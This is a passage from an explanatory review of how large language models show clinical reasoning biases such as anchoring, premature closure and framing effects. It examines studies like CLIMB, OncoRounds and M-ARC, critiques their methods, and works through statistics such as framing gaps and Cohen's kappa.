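An anchored model has the contrary finding but gives it too little weight. Premature closure means stopping the search too soon, as when a model diagnoses a panic attack without asking about the patient's legs. In another OncoRounds case, Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in its first step, without requesting the blood count that would have pointed to acute leukaemia.

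In the Einstellung effect, a familiar pattern leads the model to an answer regardless of the order of the facts. A model that has learned to link breathlessness and past anxiety with panic attacks might give that diagnosis wherever the case mentions the anxiety, so a test that only reorders the facts would miss the effect. A researcher can detect it by changing a fact so that the familiar answer becomes impossible, then checking whether the model still gives it.

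The faults can also cause one another, since a model that has already settled on a panic attack may not ask about the patient's legs. Their labels overlap too, as the OncoRounds annotation classed Claude Sonnet 4.6's Kaposi error as anchoring and Claude Opus 4.6's very similar error as premature closure.

### What order tests have found

The clearest result comes from *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. It interviewed each patient twice, with the opening findings coming from a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 identified the condition that opened the interview about twice as often as the other one, despite an instruction in the prompt not to stop at one diagnosis. Each condition opened one of the two interviews, so the gap can't arise just because some diseases are harder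 to recognise. The first diagnosis was correct here, so the harm was missing a second illness.

A further experiment kept each patient's record fixed and changed only two of the opening symptoms. GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 37% of cases when these symptoms belonged to the first condition alone, and in 51% when both conditions shared them. But the share of cases in which it named both conditions rose only from 27% to 32%.

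*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker evidence of anchoring than its title suggests. Six models rated a patient's urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in the patient's conversation with a nurse. Across 425 simulated conversations, agreement with the reference rating (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint. It was no better at the end (0.33 to 0.46). Turning on extended reasoning slightly lowered the final agreement of all six models.

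Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint. However, when they moved those four turns to the end, final agreement changed by no more than 0.034 for any model, and every confidence interval included zero. If the complaint influenced the models because it came early, moving it should have changed agreement more. The models may rely on the complaint wherever it appears, or may make poor use of the other information. Overall agreement can also stay the same while individual ratings change in opposite directions, so a count of changed ratings would be more informative.

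### Stopping the search too soon

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure broadly, as answering when it would be safer to ask for clarification, decline or refer the patient. They removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions and found that five leading models still chose one of the remaining options in 55% to 81% of cases. The multiple-choice format pushes models to pick an option, so these rates may be higher than in a consultation. But the models also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions, and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke mistakes.

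The kind of information a model receives affects when it commits to a diagnosis. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models tended to answer immediately when laboratory results came early (75.0%) but did so much less often when the same results came later (13.9%). Answering early did less harm when the diagnosis depended on laboratory results, but it led to substantially more errors for other diseases.

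In the triage experiment, Srirag and colleagues also let the models choose when to commit to a rating. Most committed a quarter of the way or halfway through the conversation that followed the main complaint, while three emergency clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the reference rating was 0.887 to 0.943, and the best model's was 0.295. Stopping early is unlikely to explain most of that gap, because the models did little better when they had to read to the end.

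OncoRounds measures how models search for information. Braitsch and colleagues gave 32 models 20 difficult cases, each with three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the hospital work-up and the final characterisation of the disease. In each round, a model could request one item of information per turn before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
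| Mean number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Fully correct diagnoses | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

In the third round, models often left genetic results unread even though the choice of treatment depended on them. Across the 32 models, the share of information obtained correlated with overall accuracy at 0.69, which corresponds to about half of the variation between models. Stronger models may both request more information and have more knowledge, so the correlation doesn't prove that requesting more would have made a given model more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B made 4.1 requests per round and had the lowest overall score, 40.2%, while Kimi K2 Thinking made only 3.0 and scored 59.0%.

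Braitsch and colleagues also report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring". Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the third round. But only 41.6% of all third-round diagnoses were fully correct, so about 58.4% of those 323 would still not have been fully correct if the first and third diagnoses were unrelated. The difference is only 7 percentage points, and some of it must come from cases that were hard in every round or models that were weak throughout.

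The reference diagnosis also became more specific from round to round. In one case it went from myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, to relapsed or refractory acute myeloid leukaemia with a complex set of chromosome changes. Several models updated their diagnosis to leukaemia but omitted the chromosome changes, so their answers counted as only partly correct. Such omissions account for most of the correct first diagnoses that later "deteriorated". Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring on an initial level of detail, but it is very different from sticking with the wrong disease.

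The reasoning traces also don't show that these biases cause most errors. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label reasoning errors in 1,008 traces from 17 models, and it found errors in only 89 (8.8%). The most common were anchoring, premature closure and the related error of search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. Even if every labelled error had been one of these three, they would have appeared in only 8.8% of traces, whereas more than half of all the diagnoses in the test were not fully correct. The labelling scheme excluded incomplete work-ups and missed findings, so it may have undercounted premature closure in particular.

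### Questions that make the familiar answer wrong

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (M-ARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke the Einstellung effect. Each question contains a familiar cue, but another detail makes the usual response wrong. Fifty-three of the questions include an option to seek more information.

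One question describes a lethargic man who takes warfarin and aspirin, which both increase the risk of bleeding. He also has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", and so has no brain. In the later paper, the same research group sets out this kind of trap in logical notation. The cue C (blood thinners) suggests H (bleeding in the brain) by default. The blocking fact B (no brain), together with general medical knowledge K, rules it out:

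K ∪ {B} ⊢ ¬H

In one question, the correct answer is to obtain more history, but GPT-4o chose to give plasma and vitamin K to counteract the patient's warfarin, citing a possible haemorrhage inside the skull. In another, a boy has no usable arm for a blood pressure cuff, and OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on his forehead.

In the February 2025 paper, the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured confidence by the agreement between answers. Even the best models were overconfident. Kim and colleagues concluded that models rely on inflexible pattern matching and perform poorly compared with physicians.

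Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, repeated the test with newer models at their highest reasoning effort. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75.1%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. The physicians' score has a wide confidence interval (55% to 75%) because only five took the test.

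Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The top five models were confidently correct on 55% to 70% of these, which in practice required at least 11 correct answers in 15 runs per question. They suggest that the models may be less susceptible than humans to the Einstellung effect. The comparison favours the models because it selects questions that these physicians did badly on. A fairer analysis would also examine how physicians did on the questions the models missed. The physicians had two hours for the exam, or about 72 seconds per question if they answered all 100.

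The newer results overturn the claim that leading models perform worse than physicians on this test. They also show that a reasoning model can reject a familiar answer when another fact rules it out. They don't establish that longer reasoning caused the improvement, since the newer models differ in other ways, and Merenda and colleagues found that switching reasoning on often lowered scores on a similar set of 100 questions. The M-ARC questions have been public since the first paper, so some newer models may have seen them in training. A question about a patient without a brain tests whether a model takes a strange premise seriously, and the result may not predict well how the model handles an ordinary emergency.

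A good M-ARC score is not evidence against anchoring either, because the questions present all the facts at once and in one order, while the CLIMB result depends on what the model learns first.

### Missing knowledge, missing evidence or anchoring

A model that gives a wrong diagnosis after a misleading start may be anchoring, but it may also not know what the decisive finding means, or may never have seen it. Four versions of the constructed case would help to separate these explanations. The table shows the answer each explanation predicts for each version, where "right" means pulmonary embolism.

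| Version of the case | Model lacks the knowledge | Model never learns of the calf | Model anchors on the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, note last | wrong | right | right |
| Full history, note first | wrong | right | wrong |
| Interview opening with the note, model chooses the questions | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Same interview, but the patient always mentions the calf | wrong | right | wrong |

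The third version is the closest to most interactive tests, but it can't distinguish between the explanations. The second column also doesn't show why the model never learned about the calf. The model may have anchored on the note when choosing its questions, even if it would have changed its diagnosis once told about the calf.

Kesmen and colleagues come closest to this design. When GPT-5.6 had the full record of a patient with two conditions, it named exactly the right pair in 10% of cases, compared with 6% when it had to gather information by asking questions. Missing evidence therefore explains little of the failure on that strict measure. When they forced the model to continue for up to twenty questions, it found an average of only 1.3 of the two conditions, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. The records contained enough information, since a simple statistical classifier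 identified the complete set of conditions in at least 79% of cases. But such a classifier learns patterns specific to the artificial patients, which a doctor or a language model has no reason to know.

Even with the full record of a patient with one condition, GPT-5.6 gave that diagnosis and no other in only 30% of cases. The model probably failed partly because it lacked knowledge or tended to list too many diagnoses. Neither problem explains why it found a condition twice as often when that condition opened the interview. However, Kesmen and colleagues swapped the openings only in interviews, so the gap combines the opening's effects on which questions the model asked and on how it weighed the answers. Swapping the order within the full record, as in the first two rows of the table, would isolate the second effect.

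OncoRounds has no comparable control. By the third round, models were requesting only about a quarter of the newly available information, so many of their errors may come from results they never received. Giving them those results just before the final answer would show how many diagnoses they could still correct.

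## Framing: the same facts in different words

Researchers can change the wording of the facts as well as their order. In the simplest framing test, a model advises on the same operation twice, once after being told that 90% of patients survive and once after being told that 10% die. *CogBias* (2026) traces the idea to a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the same outcome of an epidemic either as 200 people saved or as 400 people dead.

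### Measuring the gap between two wordings

Many of these decisions have no single right answer. One patient may accept a 10% risk of death and another may not, and two careful doctors can disagree about what to advise. But neither doctor should change the advice because the leaflet says "die" instead of "survive". The measure is therefore the difference between the recommendations in the two wordings:

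F = P(recommends surgery | survival wording) − P(recommends surgery | mortality wording)

Suppose a researcher runs each version 100 times, and the model recommends surgery 72 times with the survival wording and 54 times with the mortality wording. F is 18 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 0.067, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 31 points. The interval excludes zero, so ordinary disagreement between runs is an unlikely explanation. With 50 runs per version and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −1 to 37, and the researcher couldn't rule out noise.

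This interval applies to only one case. When gaps are averaged over many cases, a gap of +20 points in one case and a gap of −20 in another cancel out, even though the wording affected both. Averaging the sizes of the gaps without their signs avoids this but makes noise look like an effect. A model that recommends surgery half the time in either wording will still show an average gap of about 18 points if each version is run only ten times.

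Counting yes and no answers can also miss most of the changes caused by wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions described in equivalent gain and loss wordings. The type of recommendation changed in 32.41% of the groups of equivalent prompts, but the advice switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The wording mostly affected whether a model committed to a yes or no at all. The share of groups in which the type of recommendation changed ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini.

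### Ten vignettes and 500 simulated clinicians

The best-known comparison with doctors is Wang and Redelmeier's *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024). They wrote a short clinical vignette for each of ten biases and gave each vignette two wordings. According to Petrova's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025), GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro answered both versions of every vignette as 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work.

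GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the vignette gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures. This gap of 63 percentage points is larger than the 34-point gap in earlier studies of physicians. GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten vignettes. Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the lung cancer vignette, and in some other vignettes its answers shifted in the opposite direction from those of human doctors.

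If the 500 answers to each version count as independent, the interval around GPT-4's gap is narrow, from about 58 to 68 points. But that interval is for a single vignette, and another operation or set of figures might produce a very different gap. The 500 simulated clinicians were also all one model given different prompts. The physicians' figure comes from earlier studies with a similar scenario, so the two groups did not take the same test at the same time. GPT-4 may have learned the result of the famous lung cancer experiment from its training data and reproduced the pattern.

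Some of the ten pairs change more than the wording. In the hindsight vignette, GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient had a bad outcome and in none when the patient had a good one. The outcome is a new fact, although the doctor could not have known it when choosing the treatment. The vignette on base rates changes how common the disease is, so the correct answer changes too. GPT-4 calculated the probability of disease correctly in 94% of answers for the common disease and 93% for the rare one.

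Another pair of vignettes actually tests the effect of order. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis in every answer when the vignette opened with the patient coughing up blood, but in only 26% of answers when it opened with a history of chronic lung disease. This order effect is much larger than those found in newer models, though again the result comes from one case.

*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 editorial by Rodman and Zwaan, who argue that vignettes like these are often written to lure the reader into a predictable error. Finding a bias with such a vignette shows that the error can happen, but not how often it happens in a clinic.

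### When the gap disappears

Neither of Wang and Redelmeier's models was a reasoning model. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, a study in the journal *BMJ Quality and Safety*, tests models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google that reason step by step. It also uses ten scenarios, and compares the models' answers with those of 2,507 physicians on three measures:

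- bias, the difference between the answers to the versions of a scenario
- intransigence, or how little the answers vary, measured by Shannon entropy
- deviance, the difference between the model's answers and the physicians'

For a yes-or-no recommendation that a model gives with probability p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is lower when the model's recommendations vary less. It is 1 bit when the model recommends surgery half the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at 100%.

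One model mitigated six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were intransigent. The study attributes the improvement to this intransigence, with some of the bias disappearing because the model gives the same recommendation whatever the wording. Four biases persisted across the models: hindsight bias, the preference for a single explanation (Occam's razor), the post hoc fallacy (assuming that an earlier event caused a later one), and the decoy effect (an unattractive extra option changes the choice between the others).

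Arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the survival wording triples the odds that a model recommends surgery. A model that recommends it 50% of the time with the mortality wording will recommend it 75% of the time with the survival wording, a gap of 25 points. A model that starts at 98% will rise only to 99.3%. Its odds also triple, but most experiments would report the 1.3-point gap as no effect.

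A gap of zero can also reflect sound judgement, if surgery is the better choice. The figures show how often three hypothetical models recommend surgery when the alternative is a fairly safe course of drugs.

| | 90% survive | 10% die | 60% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Inflexible model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model swayed by wording | 75% | 50% | 5% |

On the first two versions, the sound model and the inflexible model both have a framing effect of zero and an entropy of zero. They differ only when a relevant fact changes. When the risk of death is 60%, the sound model stops recommending surgery, while the inflexible model still recommends it.

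Testing several levels of risk would reveal more than testing one. A model might always recommend surgery at a 10% risk of death under both wordings, but switch to the drugs at a 30% risk when the prompt gives the chance of dying and only at a 45% risk when it gives the chance of surviving. This model would show a large framing effect between 30% and 45% but none at 10%.

Deviance is harder to interpret. If 60% of physicians recommend surgery and the model always does, the two differ by 40 points even though the model agrees with the majority. A model that always gives the same answer will deviate from physicians whenever they are divided. Agreement with physicians wouldn't prove sound judgement either, since wording sways them too. So the significant deviance the study found in all ten scenarios doesn't show that the models advised badly.

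Comparing a model's entropy with that of a group of doctors has a similar problem. The doctors' answers vary because their training and experience differ. A single doctor, asked the same question a hundred times, might give the same recommendation every time without being inflexible.

Whether a choice is worded in terms of gains or losses may now matter less for reasoning models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Ge and colleagues from the same year that found reasoning models largely insensitive to this wording. Its own experiment used six models that answer directly, and let them open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The gap in choices between the two wordings narrowed in most models, but it fell within 10 points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Most of the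 details counted against the gamble, so some models may have moved towards the safe option under both wordings without becoming less sensitive to the difference.

Other kinds of wording still affect recent models. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models allocated medical care between two people and then received new information about wealth, race or caregiving, in neutral or moralised language. GPT-5-mini changed its choice nearly every time the language was moralised. GPT-5.2 changed its choice about twice as often with moralised language as with neutral language when the information concerned wealth, but hardly more often when it concerned caregiving. But moralised language can reveal what the user considers fair, so part of the change may be a response to the user's apparent wishes.

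### The patient's own words

Exam questions have a correct answer, so researchers can measure how much rewording them lowers accuracy. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each of 1,000 MedQA vignettes in three voices. The clinical voice is a doctor's prose. In the socioeconomic voice, a patient talks about symptoms alongside worries over money and work. The cultural voice draws on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered all 3,000 versions.

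Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice. All twelve models did worse with both patient voices than with the clinical voice, and the pooled loss was 9.6 points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0). Larger models showed no detectable advantage, but twelve models are too few to rule out a modest one.

These were not reasoning models. Only Qwen3-8B could write a long reasoning trace, and it ran with that mode off. Asking eleven of the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the clinical voice and 4.0 for the patient voices, but did not significantly narrow the gap between the two in any model. An instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking helped only a little. The results apply to models small enough for a hospital to run itself, and may not hold for the leading reasoning models.

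One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a form of dementia that affects behaviour and language early on. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and eight of eleven models gave the right diagnosis. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and eight of the eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom.

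That can't be the whole explanation, because in the socioeconomic version the man says that he "ain't seeing things", which isn't a metaphor, and eight models again chose Lewy body dementia. The clinical version may instead have made the case easier. The original vignette says that he is sometimes very rude to customers and has trouble managing his finances. The clinical version calls this "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", terms that doctors often use when describing Pick's disease. Interpreting the patient's behaviour is part of diagnosis, and the clinical version gives the model that interpretation.

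In 84 of the socioeconomic retellings, the generator had copied the whole original vignette after the patient's account. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice (3.2 to 10.6), so missing facts cannot explain the gap. But the clinical version may contain helpful terms that the original vignette lacks, which also weakens this comparison. Testing the original vignette on its own would show how much of the gap comes from the patient's voice and how much from the clinician's vocabulary.

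Singh and colleagues also point out that they generated the clinical voice at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient voices at 0.90, which makes the wording of the patient voices more random. The patient voices also use the first person, while the clinical voice uses the third. The researchers therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings, not that the patient's manner of speaking is the sole cause.

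### Typos, blank spaces and irrelevant details

Much smaller changes can also affect advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways that should not alter the treatment. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, replied to messages from cancer cases and a Reddit health forum. Another model call labelled each reply by whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician or to have a test or other resource.

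A model can give different advice when it receives the same message again, so Gourabathina and colleagues sampled more replies to the unchanged messages and subtracted the rate of change they found there. The table shows the remaining change, in percentage points, in advice on managing at home. "Care reduced" means that the model advised managing at home for the changed message but not for the original. The last column covers only patients who needed more care, according to clinicians.

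| Change to the message | Advice changed | Care reduced | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra blank spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, and a doctor could arguably learn something about the patient from a dramatic tone. Blank spaces carry no information about the patient, so even a small effect from them is hard to defend. With blank spaces added, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

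*Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* adds irrelevant details to 512 cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten medically insignificant sentences for each case, and the researchers scattered them through the text. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop among nine models. A single irrelevant sentence lowered its accuracy to 35.4%. With all ten sentences in one block, its accuracy was 32.9%, so scattering them did more harm.

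Two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, lost relatively little performance. Their size may explain this just as well as their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also performed well when the cases used medical abbreviations or were rewritten less formally.

The two studies conflict on the effect of blank space. Replacing the ten sentences with blank characters left Llama 3.1 8B at 39.0%, which suggests that the content of the sentences lowered performance, not the added length. But Gourabathina and colleagues also had their models diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases, where extra spaces reduced accuracy by 8.7 points when the models read the full vignette. The studies used different models and put the spaces in different positions, and either difference could explain the conflict.

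Another reason for caution about the 8.7-point drop is that all seven changes in that part of the study, from typos to swapping the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by similar amounts, between 5 and 9 points. Some of the drop may therefore come from something that all the altered runs had in common.

### When new wording changes the evidence

A change of answer is a framing effect only if the two versions contain the same evidence. Suppose the patient in the constructed case now says "my legs have felt heavy since the flight" and the text no longer mentions one swollen calf. In the earlier calculation, the probability of embolism was 69%, because the calf and the flight together were nine times as common with an embolism. If the vaguer complaint and the flight are only three times as common, the probability falls to 43%. A model that changes its answer to "panic attack" has responded correctly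 to weaker evidence.

Translating a medical question into plain language often loses detail. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a question about adjuvant radiotherapy or chemotherapy for uterine carcinosarcoma becomes "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" Uterine carcinosarcoma is a rare and aggressive type of womb cancer, so the two questions may have different answers. The study's main test avoids this problem because it varies the framing within each style. Framing lowered agreement between answers from 76.1% to 71.5% for technical questions and from 75.5% to 71.9% for plain ones, so plain language did not make the effect noticeably worse.

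A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting that the operation is a good idea, and a listener could reasonably treat the hint as evidence. This is a weaker reason to be swayed by the wording when the figures appear in a vignette without a speaker.

The three studies of reworded cases checked their facts in different ways:

| Study | Who changed the text | Check on the facts | What it leaves open |
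|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | A separate model call looked for every original fact. Three physicians reviewed 100 questions and found no fact missing or altered. | Added facts |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Llama-3-8B for four changes, fixed editing rules for five | They removed cases specific to one sex and reviewed the model's rewrites by hand. | Whether "uncertain" language makes the symptom itself less certain, and whether the patient's sex still affects the likely diagnosis |
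| *Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the irrelevant sentences and the rewriting | One clinician per type of change reviewed 51 cases and found no problem. | Rare mistakes in the other cases |

The main doubt about comparing the three voices is that the retellings added details. An AI judge found at least one new, clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, in 86% of the socioeconomic retellings and 79% of the cultural ones, against 23% of the clinical ones. The patient voices also left out the exact age in about half the cases. Singh and colleagues found that the gap did not grow with the number of added details. On the 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added no more than one relevant detail, the gap was 6.5 points. This is smaller than the overall gap of 9.6 points, but the interval (2.6 to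 10.5) includes 9.6.

Finding no mistakes in a review of 51 cases gives some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in the rest. If 6% of all 512 cases, or about 30, contained a mistake, a random sample of 51 would still miss all of them about 4% of the time. That many mistakes could explain a small drop in a large model's accuracy, but not all of Llama's 9.4-point drop.

A stricter check would have doctors diagnose the reworded cases without seeing the originals. If their diagnoses also differed from the original ones, the rewording had probably changed the evidence, although framing can affect doctors too.

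## Finding biases by reading the model's reasoning

Paired tests check for bias by changing the case and comparing the answers. Reviewers can also read the model's reasoning and mark where it goes wrong, which researchers call coding the trace. Coding takes only one run per case and works on real, unaltered patient notes. But it only identifies faults in the written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer.

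### Coding a trace for the constructed case

Reviewers typically split a trace into steps and compare each step with a list of error types. The trace below is invented.

| Step | Text of the trace | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is breathless and has a sharp pain when breathing in. | None |
| 2 | The triage note mentions previous panic attacks, so a panic attack is the leading diagnosis. | None, or anchoring |
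| 3 | Rapid breathing during a panic attack can cause both symptoms. | None |
| 4 | Long flights often make legs swell, so the calf is probably unrelated. | Confirmation bias |
| 5 | There is no need to look for another cause. Answer: panic attack. | Premature closure |

Even here, two careful reviewers could disagree. Step 2 may be anchoring, or it may be a reasonable start, since the triage note is real evidence. Long flights do make legs swell, but usually both legs, so a reviewer might record step 4 as a gap in knowledge instead of confirmation bias.

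The results also depend on the counting rules. Reviewers who record every fault would find two or three errors in this trace, while those who record only the earliest would find one and label it anchoring or confirmation bias, depending on how they read step 2.

To check that the codes don't depend on who applies them, two reviewers work independently and compare results. Simple agreement looks high whenever most traces have no error, so studies usually report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

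κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random at their usual rate. Suppose two reviewers check 100 traces for anchoring. Both see it in 12, neither sees it in 78, only reviewer A sees it in 6, and only reviewer B sees it in 4. They agree on 90 traces, so pₒ is 0.90. A uses the code for 18% of traces and B for 16%, so pₑ is 0.18 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.84, or about 0.72, and κ is about 0.65.

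Kappa can be low when a code is rare, even if reviewers agree on almost every trace. Suppose two reviewers code 100 traces. Both see anchoring in one trace, neither sees it in 95, and each alone sees it in two. They agree on 96% of traces, but κ is only 0.31. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, which tests advice on drugs that protect the kidneys, raters agreed on 66 of 68 judgements about unsupported recommendations, but there were too few positive cases for kappa to be meaningful.

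The last step is to compare the codes with the answers and with the likely harm to patients. Reviewers have to code the traces behind correct answers as well as wrong ones. Finding confirmation bias in 30% of the traces behind wrong answers suggests that it causes errors only if it is less common in the traces behind correct answers.

### GPT-4 and real cancer notes

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) coded 1,422 responses, both right and wrong, from GPT-4-32k, a 2023 version of GPT-4. It is not a reasoning model, and it wrote out its steps because it was prompted to. The study appeared as a preprint in November 2025, and the newsletter AI-Rx cites a 2026 version in *npj Digital Medicine*.

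Kenaston and colleagues built their list of error types on 40 notes from the CORAL collection, half about breast cancer and half about pancreatic cancer. GPT-4 answered 15 questions about each note, which gave 600 responses. They then tested the list on 822 responses about 24 Mayo Clinic patients with prostate cancer, six at each of four stages of the disease. In these patients' notes, they hid the doctor's own assessment and plan. The questions required GPT-4 to extract facts, analyse them or recommend care.

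The list has three tiers, from general to specific. The top tier separates broad kinds of failure, such as misunderstanding the material and reasoning badly about it. The middle tier describes the fault in the argument, such as a false association or a missing step. The most specific tier contains terms from research on doctors' errors, including anchoring and confirmation bias, along with "stark omission". Under this scheme, GPT-4 showed confirmation bias when it focused on data that fit a preliminary impression and dismissed data that contradicted it. Reviewers looked for the earliest identifiable failure and could give a response more than one label.

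The abstract reports reasoning errors in 23% of GPT-4's interpretations, but the discussion reports them in 19.7%. The discussion also attributes 85.4% of all mistakes to reasoning. Since 85.4% of 23% is 19.6%, the 23% figure probably counts errors of every kind.

Confirmation bias accounted for 31.6% of the errors in extraction and analysis, while anchoring was the most common bias in recommendations. The label "confirmation bias" is hard to justify for extraction errors from the text alone. If a model reports an outdated tumour stage from a long note, it may have kept its first interpretation despite later evidence, or it may have missed a later line.

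Kenaston and colleagues warn that a model can reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning, but they don't count how often GPT-4 did so. Their closest measure is a plot of how often recommendations with reasoning errors still followed guidelines, and it shows no percentages.

They do relate the errors to likely harm. Reviewers rated 487 recommendations from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (clinically optimal) and compared them with the 2024 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Agreement between reviewers on these ratings was high, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.85, but the kappas do not cover the error labels.

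Recommendations with reasoning errors had lower scores and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omission were associated with the lowest scores, while misunderstandings were rare and had little effect. The risk seemed greatest when GPT-4 advised on managing metastatic cancer that no longer responded to hormone-lowering treatment.

That doesn't show that the faulty reasoning caused the bad advice. A difficult case can produce both a muddled argument and a poor recommendation, and a reviewer who dislikes a recommendation may look harder for faults in the argument. No patient received the advice, so the harm is the reviewers' estimate. Kenaston and colleagues didn't have doctors answer the same questions, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 made more of these errors than a clinician would.

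### Automated graders

Coding by hand is slow, so Kenaston and colleagues asked three language models to code the CORAL responses: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human reviewers had found errors in 120 responses and none in 483. (These add up to 603, three more than the 600 responses in the study's description.)

When the graders worked down the three tiers, they agreed with the human coding on only 25% to 35% of the flawed responses, depending on the grader. They correctly passed 87% to 95% of the sound ones. Asking about each type of error separately raised Claude's agreement on flawed responses from 26% to 44%, but didn't consistently help the other two graders.

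Overall accuracy hides this weakness. Across both methods, the graders were right on 76% to 83% of all responses, but a grader that passed every response would have been right on 80%. Some failures were disagreements about the type of error, and Kenaston and colleagues judge the graders reasonably good at noticing that something was wrong. A hospital could perhaps use such a grader to choose responses for human review, but it couldn't use one to measure how common anchoring is.

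The same doubt applies to the staged cancer cases in OncoRounds, where Claude Opus 4.6, the automated grader, found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of traces. This grader is much newer and may miss far fewer errors, but the low count could still reflect either sound reasoning or missed errors. Only a sample coded by humans can show which it is.

### Smaller studies of reasoning models

There is less evidence on actual reasoning models, and most of it comes only from wrong answers. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 MedQA questions, and the model answered 93 correctly. One practising clinician reviewed the medical reasoning behind the seven errors, so the study did not measure whether a second clinician would agree.

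The study's summary labels only one of R1's seven errors "anchoring bias". In that case, a baby was vomiting bile, and R1 stuck to the textbook diagnosis of duodenal atresia, a complete blockage of the upper gut, even though the vomiting had started only at three weeks and the scans before birth were normal. Several of the other errors look more like gaps in knowledge. In one, R1 confused the properties of two enzymes, and in another it chose surgery for a blocked leg artery without first giving a blood thinner.

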